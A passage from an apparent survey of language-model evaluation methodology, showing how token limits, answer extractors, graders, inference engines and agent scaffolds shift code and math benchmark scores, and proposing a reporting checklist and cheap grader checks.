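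The 93-point range depends on an eight-token limit, which suits tests with single-letter answers but is unrealistic for word problems. The 256-token result is more relevant because Fast-dLLM used that limit in its own tests. Here it lowers the score by more than 41 points, while Minerva's old limit of 512 lowers it by about one point.

A reply that hits the token limit can still be scored correct. With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of replies finished, but the grader marked 51.55% correct. At least a tenth of all replies were therefore cut off and still marked correct, probably because the model had already computed the answer and was restating it. The extractor can also take the wrong text from an unfinished reply. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) describes an extractor that uses the last line when the model runs out of tokens before giving an answer.

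In a second sweep, raising the token limit above 1,024 made no difference to accuracy. The average reply grew only from 290 to 293 tokens when the limit rose to 4,096, since the model usually stopped before reaching it. But a limit that suits one mode of a model can sharply lower its score in another. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens of a short limit on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

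Even a generous token limit doesn't guarantee an answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven small reasoning models 32,000 tokens per problem. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, most of the models rarely reached the limit, but OpenReason-7B was still reasoning when it did so on 27.7% of the tasks. On harder coding benchmarks, several models reached the limit more than half the time. Of the replies that reached it, 94% contained a repeating loop, so a higher limit would have let few of them finish.

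Forcing the model to stop reasoning worked better. Twist and colleagues kept the overall token limit but inserted the end-of-reasoning token after a set number of tokens. With a moderate setting, the average pass@1 of one model, CodeReason-7B, rose by almost 20 points. They chose the best setting after seeing the results, so the gain is an upper estimate. These failures also differ from missed answers in the grading equation, because the model never gave an answer to grade.

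Researchers can test a lower token limit on a left-to-right model by cutting its stored replies short, because the model can't see the limit and would have written the same text up to that point. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.8-27B write up to 250,000 tokens on each of 100 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. They then cut the replies at 128,000 tokens, extracted the code again and graded it. The score fell from 70.0% to 66.8%. Cutting stored replies doesn't work for diffusion models, where the limit affects every prediction.

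Both limits are reasonable, and the 3.2-point difference is a fair estimate of how much such a choice can change a score. Leaving out the replies without code has a larger effect, raising the score at 128,000 tokens from 66.8% to 71.8%. Outside code and math, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited a cybersecurity benchmark that dropped unreadable answers from the total. Giving those answers the worst possible mark instead lowered scores by up to 85.4 points.

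### Required formats and function names

Verma also compared free text with two methods that people often call "JSON output", using 200 GSM8K problems and five random seeds. In one, the prompt requests JSON. In the other, the software enforces it by letting the model choose only tokens that keep the output valid.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
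| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Enforcing JSON lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points and Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2, so one model's result is weak evidence of how another will respond. Both settings are plausible, since many applications need valid JSON. The gains from merely requesting JSON are harder to interpret. An answer is easier to find in a named field than in free text, so the higher scores may partly reflect fewer missed answers.

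In Verma's first attempt, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% with free-text answers because he had left reasoning mode on and the replies hit the generation limit. He caught the mistake because the model normally scores above 90%. A five-point error would have looked like a real effect of the format.

Leaving the function name out of MBPP prompts greatly lowered one model's score. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier study whose prompts described each function but omitted the name that the tests call. On 257 MBPP problems, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 12.45% without the names and 79.38% when it generated new answers with them. MBPP's original prompt avoids the problem by including the tests. Few people would choose to hide the name, but the faulty prompt came from a real evaluation, so researchers can end up using scores produced by an indefensible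 setting.

### Three graders on MATH-500

Sang, Xu and colleagues, who train Qwen3 models on math, first saw their grading problem when the prompt and the grader changed together. Their paper, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode off. In one setup, the prompt asked for a boxed answer and the grader read the box. In the other, the prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", and the grader compared that line as a string. The answer-line setup scored between 20 and 42 points lower on MATH-500.

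To separate the causes, they searched the answer-line replies for correct boxed answers that the grader had missed. These made up 18.1% of replies from the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.7% from the 32-billion-parameter model. They attributed the rest of the gap to worse reasoning under an unfamiliar instruction. For the 14-billion-parameter model, worse reasoning would account for about 25 of the 29 points between the two setups, averaged over MATH-500 and two smaller contest sets.

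A later experiment with stored replies casts doubt on this explanation. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post by Zhengze Zhou, one of the group, uses nearly the same answer-line prompt with reasoning mode on. Each model wrote eight replies to every MATH-500 problem, and three graders scored all 4,000 of its replies. The first grader looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares strings. The second does the same but uses the boxed answer if it finds no such line. The third is Math-Verify with its default settings.

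| Model | Answer line, strings | Answer line or box, strings | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B after CRISP | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B after CRISP | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

CRISP is a training method that the post's author helped develop. In the post, "base" refers to Qwen3's ordinary chat models before CRISP training, not to base models that only continue text.

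The answer-line prompt evidently did little harm to reasoning here, since Math-Verify accepted about 95% of the replies. Even with the box as a fallback, string comparison missed 19% of the smaller model's answers that Math-Verify accepted and 24% of the larger model's. Sang and colleagues' search counted only correct answers in boxes, so a correct answer on the "Answer:" line would have counted as bad reasoning if string comparison rejected its notation. Larger models wrote that line more often, so this misclassification may also explain why so few of their failures looked like extraction errors. The two experiments used different reasoning modes, so the question remains open.

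Reading only the answer line gives 18.55%, which is so low for this model that any careful evaluator would investigate, even if the method seemed reasonable because the prompt asks for that line. A score of 78.15% is far more likely to pass unnoticed. According to Zhengze Zhou, the scores of 70% to 80% commonly reported for Qwen3 on MATH-500 come from the kind of grader that produced this 78.15%. The 18.2-point gap between that grader and Math-Verify is therefore the most important in the table, although the gap to the answer-line grader is much larger.

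Even a careful evaluator can use the weaker comparison by accident. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes grading code that falls back to it when a software package is missing. The fallback would reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2, and an incomplete installation lowered accuracy without any warning.

The 18.2 points may slightly overstate how many correct answers string comparison missed, because some of the answers that Math-Verify recovers may be wrong. The post's examples include 2√2 for √8, which is correct, and x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)². The post doesn't give the problems, but if one asked the model to factor x² − 2x + 1, the second answer would only repeat the question, and symbolic comparison would still mark it correct.

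### A gain and a loss from the same training

CRISP trains a model to reason more briefly by having it imitate its own behavior under a prompt that asks for concise answers. It cut Qwen3-8B's average MATH-500 reply from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The measured change in accuracy depends on the grader. Accuracy rose by 66.4 points under the answer-line grader and by 7.6 points under the same grader with the box fallback, but fell by 3.4 points under Math-Verify. The 14-billion-parameter model follows the same pattern.

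Before training, Qwen3-8B usually boxed its answer and often left out the line that the prompt requested. After training, it often wrote a plain "Answer:" line and no box. The box fallback added 59.6 points before training but only 0.7 after. This change in where the model puts its answer accounts for nearly 59 points of the apparent gain. The other 7.6 points may come largely from plainer notation, such as `1/2` without LaTeX, which string comparison handles better.

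The same plain style hurts scores under Math-Verify, which by default reads boxes, LaTeX and ordinary numbers but can miss a word such as "Evelyn", a letter such as "B", or a set written in plain text. The trained model could follow the prompt exactly, give the right answer and score zero for it.

Zhengze Zhou fixed this with a fourth grading method, which runs Math-Verify on the whole reply, then puts the text after "Answer:" in a box and runs it on that, accepting the reply if either check succeeds. This method accepted another 129 of the trained 8-billion-parameter model's 4,000 replies and another 219 of the 14-billion-parameter model's, raising their scores to about 96.2% and 96.5%. It added at most 0.7 points to either model's score from before training. Under this method, training lowered the smaller model's score by less than a point and raised the larger model's by between one and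 two points, instead of lowering it by 3.5.

Accepting either the boxed answer or the final line could give false credit when the two differ. The small effect on the untrained models suggests that this was rare. The post also advises using one grader for both models in a comparison, but every column of its table already does that, and training appears to help in some columns but not in others.

### When the standard code grader is wrong

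Unit tests avoid most disputes about notation, but some researchers replace them with a language model that reads the code. Fetanat compared the two methods on stored answers to 421 HumanEval and MBPP problems. The answers came from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of it trained with rewards from a model judge. For reasons Fetanat couldn't identify, 66.9% of the trained version's answers weren't valid Python, mostly because of an extra closing bracket.

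| Grader | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, trained | Pass@128, original | Pass@128, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 84.1% | 68.1% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| Model judge and syntax check | 83.9% | 27.6% | 97.2% | 66.5% |
| Unit tests | 33.7% | 11.4% | 44.2% | 28.3% |

The judge accepted 60.6% of the trained version's invalid programs. At pass@128 its scores for the two models are almost equal, because one wrongly accepted program among 128 attempts is enough for a problem to count as solved. The extraction rule barely affected the share of valid programs, which was 33.10% when taking the last fenced block and 33.12% when accepting any valid block. The unit-test scores rank the two models more credibly than the judge does, but they understate how well either can program because these answers came from the MBPP prompts without function names.

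Gao and colleagues were testing a method in which a fresh copy of a model acts as manager, planning the work and assigning it to further copies. While reading transcripts, they found two faults in LiveCodeBench's own grader. They corrected the faults and regraded the stored programs.

| Model | Original grader | Corrected score | Gain from input fix | Gain from answer-key fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
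| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | 90.4% | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.8% | 80.8% | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra with manager | 72.6% | 88.0% | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with manager | 84.4% | 92.4% | 5.4 | 2.6 |

The input fault affected programs that read their data with `sys.stdin.buffer.readline()`. The grader returned the first line of the input every time, so even a correct program never received the rest. Of the 5,425 programs, 371 used this command, and 86% of those failed, compared with 18% of the others. Claude Fable 5 never used it, so this fault did not lower its score. The answer-key fault affected four problems with several valid answers, for which the grader accepted only one.

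These corrections change the study's conclusions. The manager's benefit for GPT-5.6-Terra grows from 2.8 points to 7.2. Qwen3.8-27B with a manager moves from three points behind Claude Fable 5 to two points ahead, though that lead is too small to be statistically reliable. Gao and colleagues had an interest in that outcome, but the input fault is clearly a programming error, and they applied both fixes to every model. They regraded only failed programs with a known reason for misgrading. When they later reran everything, they found only 25 more programs they had missed among 11,800 records.

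Evaluators can avoid mistakes such as an eight-token limit or a missing function name. But GPT-5.6-Terra's score of 69.8% was 11 points too low even with a sensible generation limit and the benchmark's official grader.

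## 2024–2026: What a comparison between models has to report

Gao and colleagues could correct LiveCodeBench's scores because they had kept every program the models wrote. Readers of a published score usually have only the percentage and a paragraph or two about the setup. Since 2024, several groups have proposed what else a paper should report.

### Proposals for standard practice

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* compares reusing a benchmark to a game of telephone, in which one group designs the test, others rewrite it for their own software, and details are lost each time. It recommends that researchers release their exact evaluation code or, if they can't, publish their prompts and describe the rest of the method, including generation settings and the rules for extracting answers. It cautions that publishing the prompts is necessary but not enough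 to make a result reproducible. It also calls for a shared reporting standard, because none was in common use. In the meantime, many papers name a task and version of lm-evaluation-harness, which specifies most settings in one line if nobody changed the defaults.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard for evaluation settings. Published scores for Mistral-7B on the science test ARC-Challenge ranged from 54.9% to 60.0%, while the standard gives 78.6% with a prompt that lists the answer options. It specifies, with reasons, the prompt layout, five hand-picked worked examples for each test, the sample of questions, and how to adjust answer probabilities for length. But it was developed on base models and covers ten multiple-choice tests, so it does not cover code fences or boxed answers.

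Later documents cover more kinds of test in less detail. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), AI developers should describe the prompts, sampling, tools and resource limits behind the evaluations in their model reports. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft guide for public comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Under this guidance, evaluators should keep full logs, record the model version, provider, code commit, prompts and scoring settings, and check automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample.

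Some of this advice doesn't work well for small benchmarks. The guide says to tune prompts on different problems from the ones used for the final score, and suggests keeping 20–30% of a benchmark for that score. On HumanEval, this would leave 33 to 49 problems for the final score, each worth two to three percentage points. Tuning on MBPP tasks outside the test set would be more practical.

### Whether papers comply

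Most papers don't report enough. For *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) collected more than 35,000 papers published at five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to find the 9,018 that ran open models locally. Three quarters of those linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that didn't, only 36% named the inference engine, the software that loads a model's weights and generates its tokens.

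A link to code often leaves the setup unclear too. Of the 6,098 GitHub repositories, 63% listed their software dependencies, 29% contained code without such a list, and the rest were deleted, were empty or held only documentation. (The paper's text describes the 29% as "over a third".) The 63% figure is a generous measure of reproducibility, because a list of dependencies may not give version numbers.

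Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluator's records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developer's contained none. Some gaps may come from the study's databases, which could omit a setting that the original paper gives. A record could also pass the check without identifying the extractor, because the check relies mainly on temperature and other sampling settings, the generation limit, the prompt and the reasoning mode.

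When more than one organization had reported a score on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs, so readers seldom have a second score that could expose a grading error.

Researchers mostly agree that they should report more. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), over 80% of the researchers surveyed called the exact model version essential, but only 16.4% of the papers examined reported it.

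### The inference engine as a hidden setting

Pape and colleagues also measured how much an unreported engine can change a score. They ran five models on five engines and on a reference implementation, Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware the same, and the models always chose the most likely token. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent for two of the models.

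| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 90.83 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 90.47 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 90.45 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 90.45 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 90.45 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 90.75 |

The DeepSeek model's scores span 16.60 points across the five engines and the reference, and 16.45 points across the engines alone. Four of the six systems score within a quarter of a point of each other, so most of the spread comes from Ollama. Two default settings account for most of Ollama's shortfall.

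Ollama adds a beginning-of-text token to the prompt, even when the harness has already applied the chat template and set the prompt to pass through unchanged. Removing the token raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 7.35 points. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty by default, which makes the model less likely to reuse earlier tokens. This is a poor default for arithmetic, where solutions have to repeat the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised accuracy by 11.67 points in a separate test. LMDeploy adds the same extra token for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised accuracy by 4.70 points, which brought LMDeploy level with the other engines. Removing the token made no difference for Qwen3-4B, whose template doesn't include it.

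Smaller differences remain after these corrections because engines round and add numbers in different orders. These differences matter most on small tests. On GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, the spread between engines ranged from 3.5 to 8.6 points across the five models.

An evaluator who pays a provider to run an open model has even less control. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, found that some providers cut replies off before reaching their advertised generation limit and others returned empty replies. One provider didn't receive the requested reasoning level for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

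### Does one pipeline keep rankings valid?

Researchers often answer worries about the harness by saying they ran every model through the same one. This is a good defense because equal grading errors shrink the gap between two models but keep their order, which is what most readers want to know. Unequal errors also keep the order if the true gap is large enough. In Pape and colleagues' tests, 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the reference. Epoch AI also warns that the alternative, customizing a harness for each model, risks tuning it to the test.

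How unequal the errors can be before the order changes follows from the equation for grading errors. Let model A truly solve a share a_A of the problems and model B a smaller share a_B. Suppose that the grader gives no false credit and misses a share m_A of A's correct answers but none of B's. A then stays ahead only while

m_A < (a_A − a_B) / a_A.

If model A solves 80% of the problems and model B solves 60%, the grader can miss up to a quarter of A's correct answers without changing the order. If they solve 92% and 90%, the limit is 2.2%, or ten answers on MATH-500. The defense works for large gaps, and for small gaps between models that write their answers in nearly the same way. It is weakest for claims that a new model or method is a point or two better, which is where papers rely on it most.

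Several comparisons have been reversed because a grader made more errors on some models than on others, even though the same grader was used throughout. Extra text in the outputs made CodeLLaMa-13B score below InCoder-6B, markdown fences made the best of three diffusion models appear worse than its untrained base, and string comparison made CRISP's small loss on MATH-500 appear to be a gain. Lyu's study of base models also found unequal error rates on multiple-choice tests.

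Two models can keep the same order while the gap between them changes greatly with the evaluation setup. Qwen3-4B leads the DeepSeek model on GSM8K by 12.4 points with transformers and by 28.9 with Ollama. Each comparison uses the same pipeline for both models. Gu and colleagues list a similar case on ARC-Challenge. Llama-3-8B led Llama-2-13B by 0.8 points on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored the text of each answer, and by 11.0 points in Meta's own results, which used lettered options.

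Developers can also train models to fit a fixed public pipeline. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, some developers trained models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness. A model trained this way has a lower m than competing models because the pipeline never changes.

The International Network recommends using the same scoring rules for every model but says that prompts and generation settings, which the defense usually treats together with scoring, may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. This recommendation seems right, as long as someone checks the scoring rules on each model's replies. Verma suggests labeling a comparison as a "controlled common-prompt comparison" if every model gets identical prompt text, and as a comparison of the models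 as people would actually run them if each model gets its own template.

### A reporting list

The settings listed below have changed scores on code and math benchmarks. Most can be reported in a short appendix and a link.

| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and examples | full text, with the number and order of worked examples | Reordering the same five examples moved Qwen3-8B between 35.8% and 69.8% on MMLU in a test by Verma |
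| Chat template | template version, system message, reasoning mode | A default system message may ask for a box that the printed prompt doesn't mention |
| Stop strings and generation limit | both, and the share of replies that hit the limit | The grader scores a reply cut off before its answer like a wrong one |
| Harness version | code commit and task name, plus the engine, its version and numerical precision | Parsing rules change under the same task name, and engines have hidden defaults |
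| Extraction and cleaning code | the code itself, or a link to a fixed version | "We extract the final answer" describes rules that differ by tens of points |
| Equivalence check or unit tests | library, version and how the harness calls it; for code, the test set's version and time limit | Two configurations of one library can disagree, and MBPP+ has had both 399 and 378 tasks |
| Extraction rate | share of replies with a readable answer, for each model | A difference between models warns of unequal missed answers |
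| Sampling and uncertainty | temperature, samples per problem, number of problems, confidence interval | A lead of three HumanEval problems can be chance |
| Stored outputs | every raw reply and its verdict | Anyone can correct a grading error without running the model again |

The extraction rate is the easiest of these to add, but papers rarely report it. A high rate doesn't prove that the extraction is accurate, since a rule that takes the last number in a response will almost always find one, whether or not it is the model's answer.

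A comparison has to specify which kind of uncertainty it reports. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* distinguishes between how much a score would change if the model answered the same questions again and how much it would change on new questions of the same kind. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the first kind. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about nine points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and about one point on MATH-500. They recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit precision for a single run at temperature zero.

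Two published scores illustrate the list. One is Verma's HumanEval score for Qwen3-14B. The other is the MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary step-by-step solution, from Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compared methods such as self-criticism with sampling more answers. "Not stated" means the setting doesn't appear with the score or in the description of the experiment. The confidence intervals are based only on the number of problems.

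| Item | HumanEval: Qwen3-14B, 87.80% | MATH-500: Qwen2.5-7B, 66.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and examples | not stated | chain-of-thought prompt, released with the code |
| Chat template | not stated, nor is the reasoning mode | not stated |
| Stop strings and generation limit | not stated | 1,024 tokens; stop strings not stated |
| Harness version | harness not named; vLLM 0.11.0, 16-bit weights | own harness, released; llama.cpp, 8-bit weights |
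| Extraction and cleaning code | not stated | last box, or else the text after "the answer is", or else the last number |
| Equivalence check or unit tests | HumanEval's unit tests; time limit not stated | normalised strings, or a numeric match |
| Extraction rate | not stated | a rate of unreadable answers, given with the results |
| Sampling and uncertainty | temperature 0, one run, 164 problems; about ±5 points | temperature 0, one run, 150 of the 500 problems; about ±7.5 points |
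| Stored outputs | not distributed | every reply released |

The gaps in the HumanEval column make one comparison harder to interpret. Verma compares this score with 84.76% for a compressed version of the same model, a difference of five problems, and suggests several possible causes, including sampling noise. Compression may also have changed how the model laid out its code, which a reader can't rule out without an extraction rate for each version. Verma's checklist asks for the extractor, the truncation rate and the raw outputs, so the omission is probably due to the work full reporting takes rather than disagreement about its value.

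The MATH-500 score is less precise but easier to check, because anyone can download the replies and apply an extractor other than Mirzaei's. Comparisons within the paper have less uncertainty than ±7.5 points, because every method answered the same 150 questions. The standard error of a difference between two methods was between 1.3 and 3.2 points, so the study could typically detect differences of five or six points. Reporting the verdict on each problem lets other researchers make the same kind of paired comparison.

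### Two cheap checks on a grader

Researchers can test a grader before running any model by giving it known correct answers. Mirzaei wrote a mock reply containing the boxed reference answer for each of the 500 MATH-500 problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Each answer appeared in six forms: unchanged, with extra spaces before LaTeX commands, with `\dfrac` for `\frac`, with resizable parentheses, with a period at the end, and with an extra pair of braces. The grader accepted all of them. The test takes no GPU time and would have exposed the `\dfrac` failures that other researchers found in their MATH-500 grading only by reading replies.

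Mirzaei's conclusion that any remaining failures come from the model, not the grader, is too strong. Every mock reply had a boxed answer, so the test doesn't cover replies without one. It also doesn't cover answers that equal the key but use a different algebraic form. A better set of test replies would copy the formats that the evaluated models use, which a researcher can learn by reading twenty or thirty replies from each. It would also include wrong answers, such as the key plus one, to check whether the grader marks them correct.

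The same method works for code. A researcher can put each of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions in a markdown fence, after an introductory sentence, above a helper function, or before a second block of example calls, as a chat model might. All of these programs should pass, so any failure indicates a fault in the extractor or the cleaning code.

The other check is to score the stored outputs again with a second grader and compare the results for each model. If switching graders changes every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking is probably safe. If one model gains eight points and another gains none, either the first grader missed more of one model's correct answers or the second is giving false credit, and someone has to read the replies on which the graders disagree. The second grader should look for answers in different places than the first, because two graders that check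 only the last box will both reject correct answers from a model that doesn't use boxes.

Reading a random sample of the replies that both graders rejected can reveal correct answers that both missed. If a sample of 100 contains none, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 3% of all such replies are correct. For a model with 30% of its replies rejected by both graders, that bound limits the loss in its score to about 0.9 points. The reading takes an hour or two and is enough to support a five-point lead, but not a half-point one.

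### Coding agents

For coding agents, the harness also includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools for searching files, editing them and running commands, and controls what it sees after each step. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, two models from 2025. A better extractor can't make up this difference, because the tools affect which bugs the model fixes. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring how much a model can do.

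Papers on agents often omit these details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes two papers that reported scores on the same benchmark with different scaffolds, without either specifying exactly which scaffold it used. It also found graders described without a version and scores from unexplained subsets of a benchmark. Leaving out tasks can change a score even when the reason is innocent. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on the results for the missing 23. For an agent, the reporting list also needs the scaffold and its version, the tools, the tasks attempted, and any limits on steps, time or cost.
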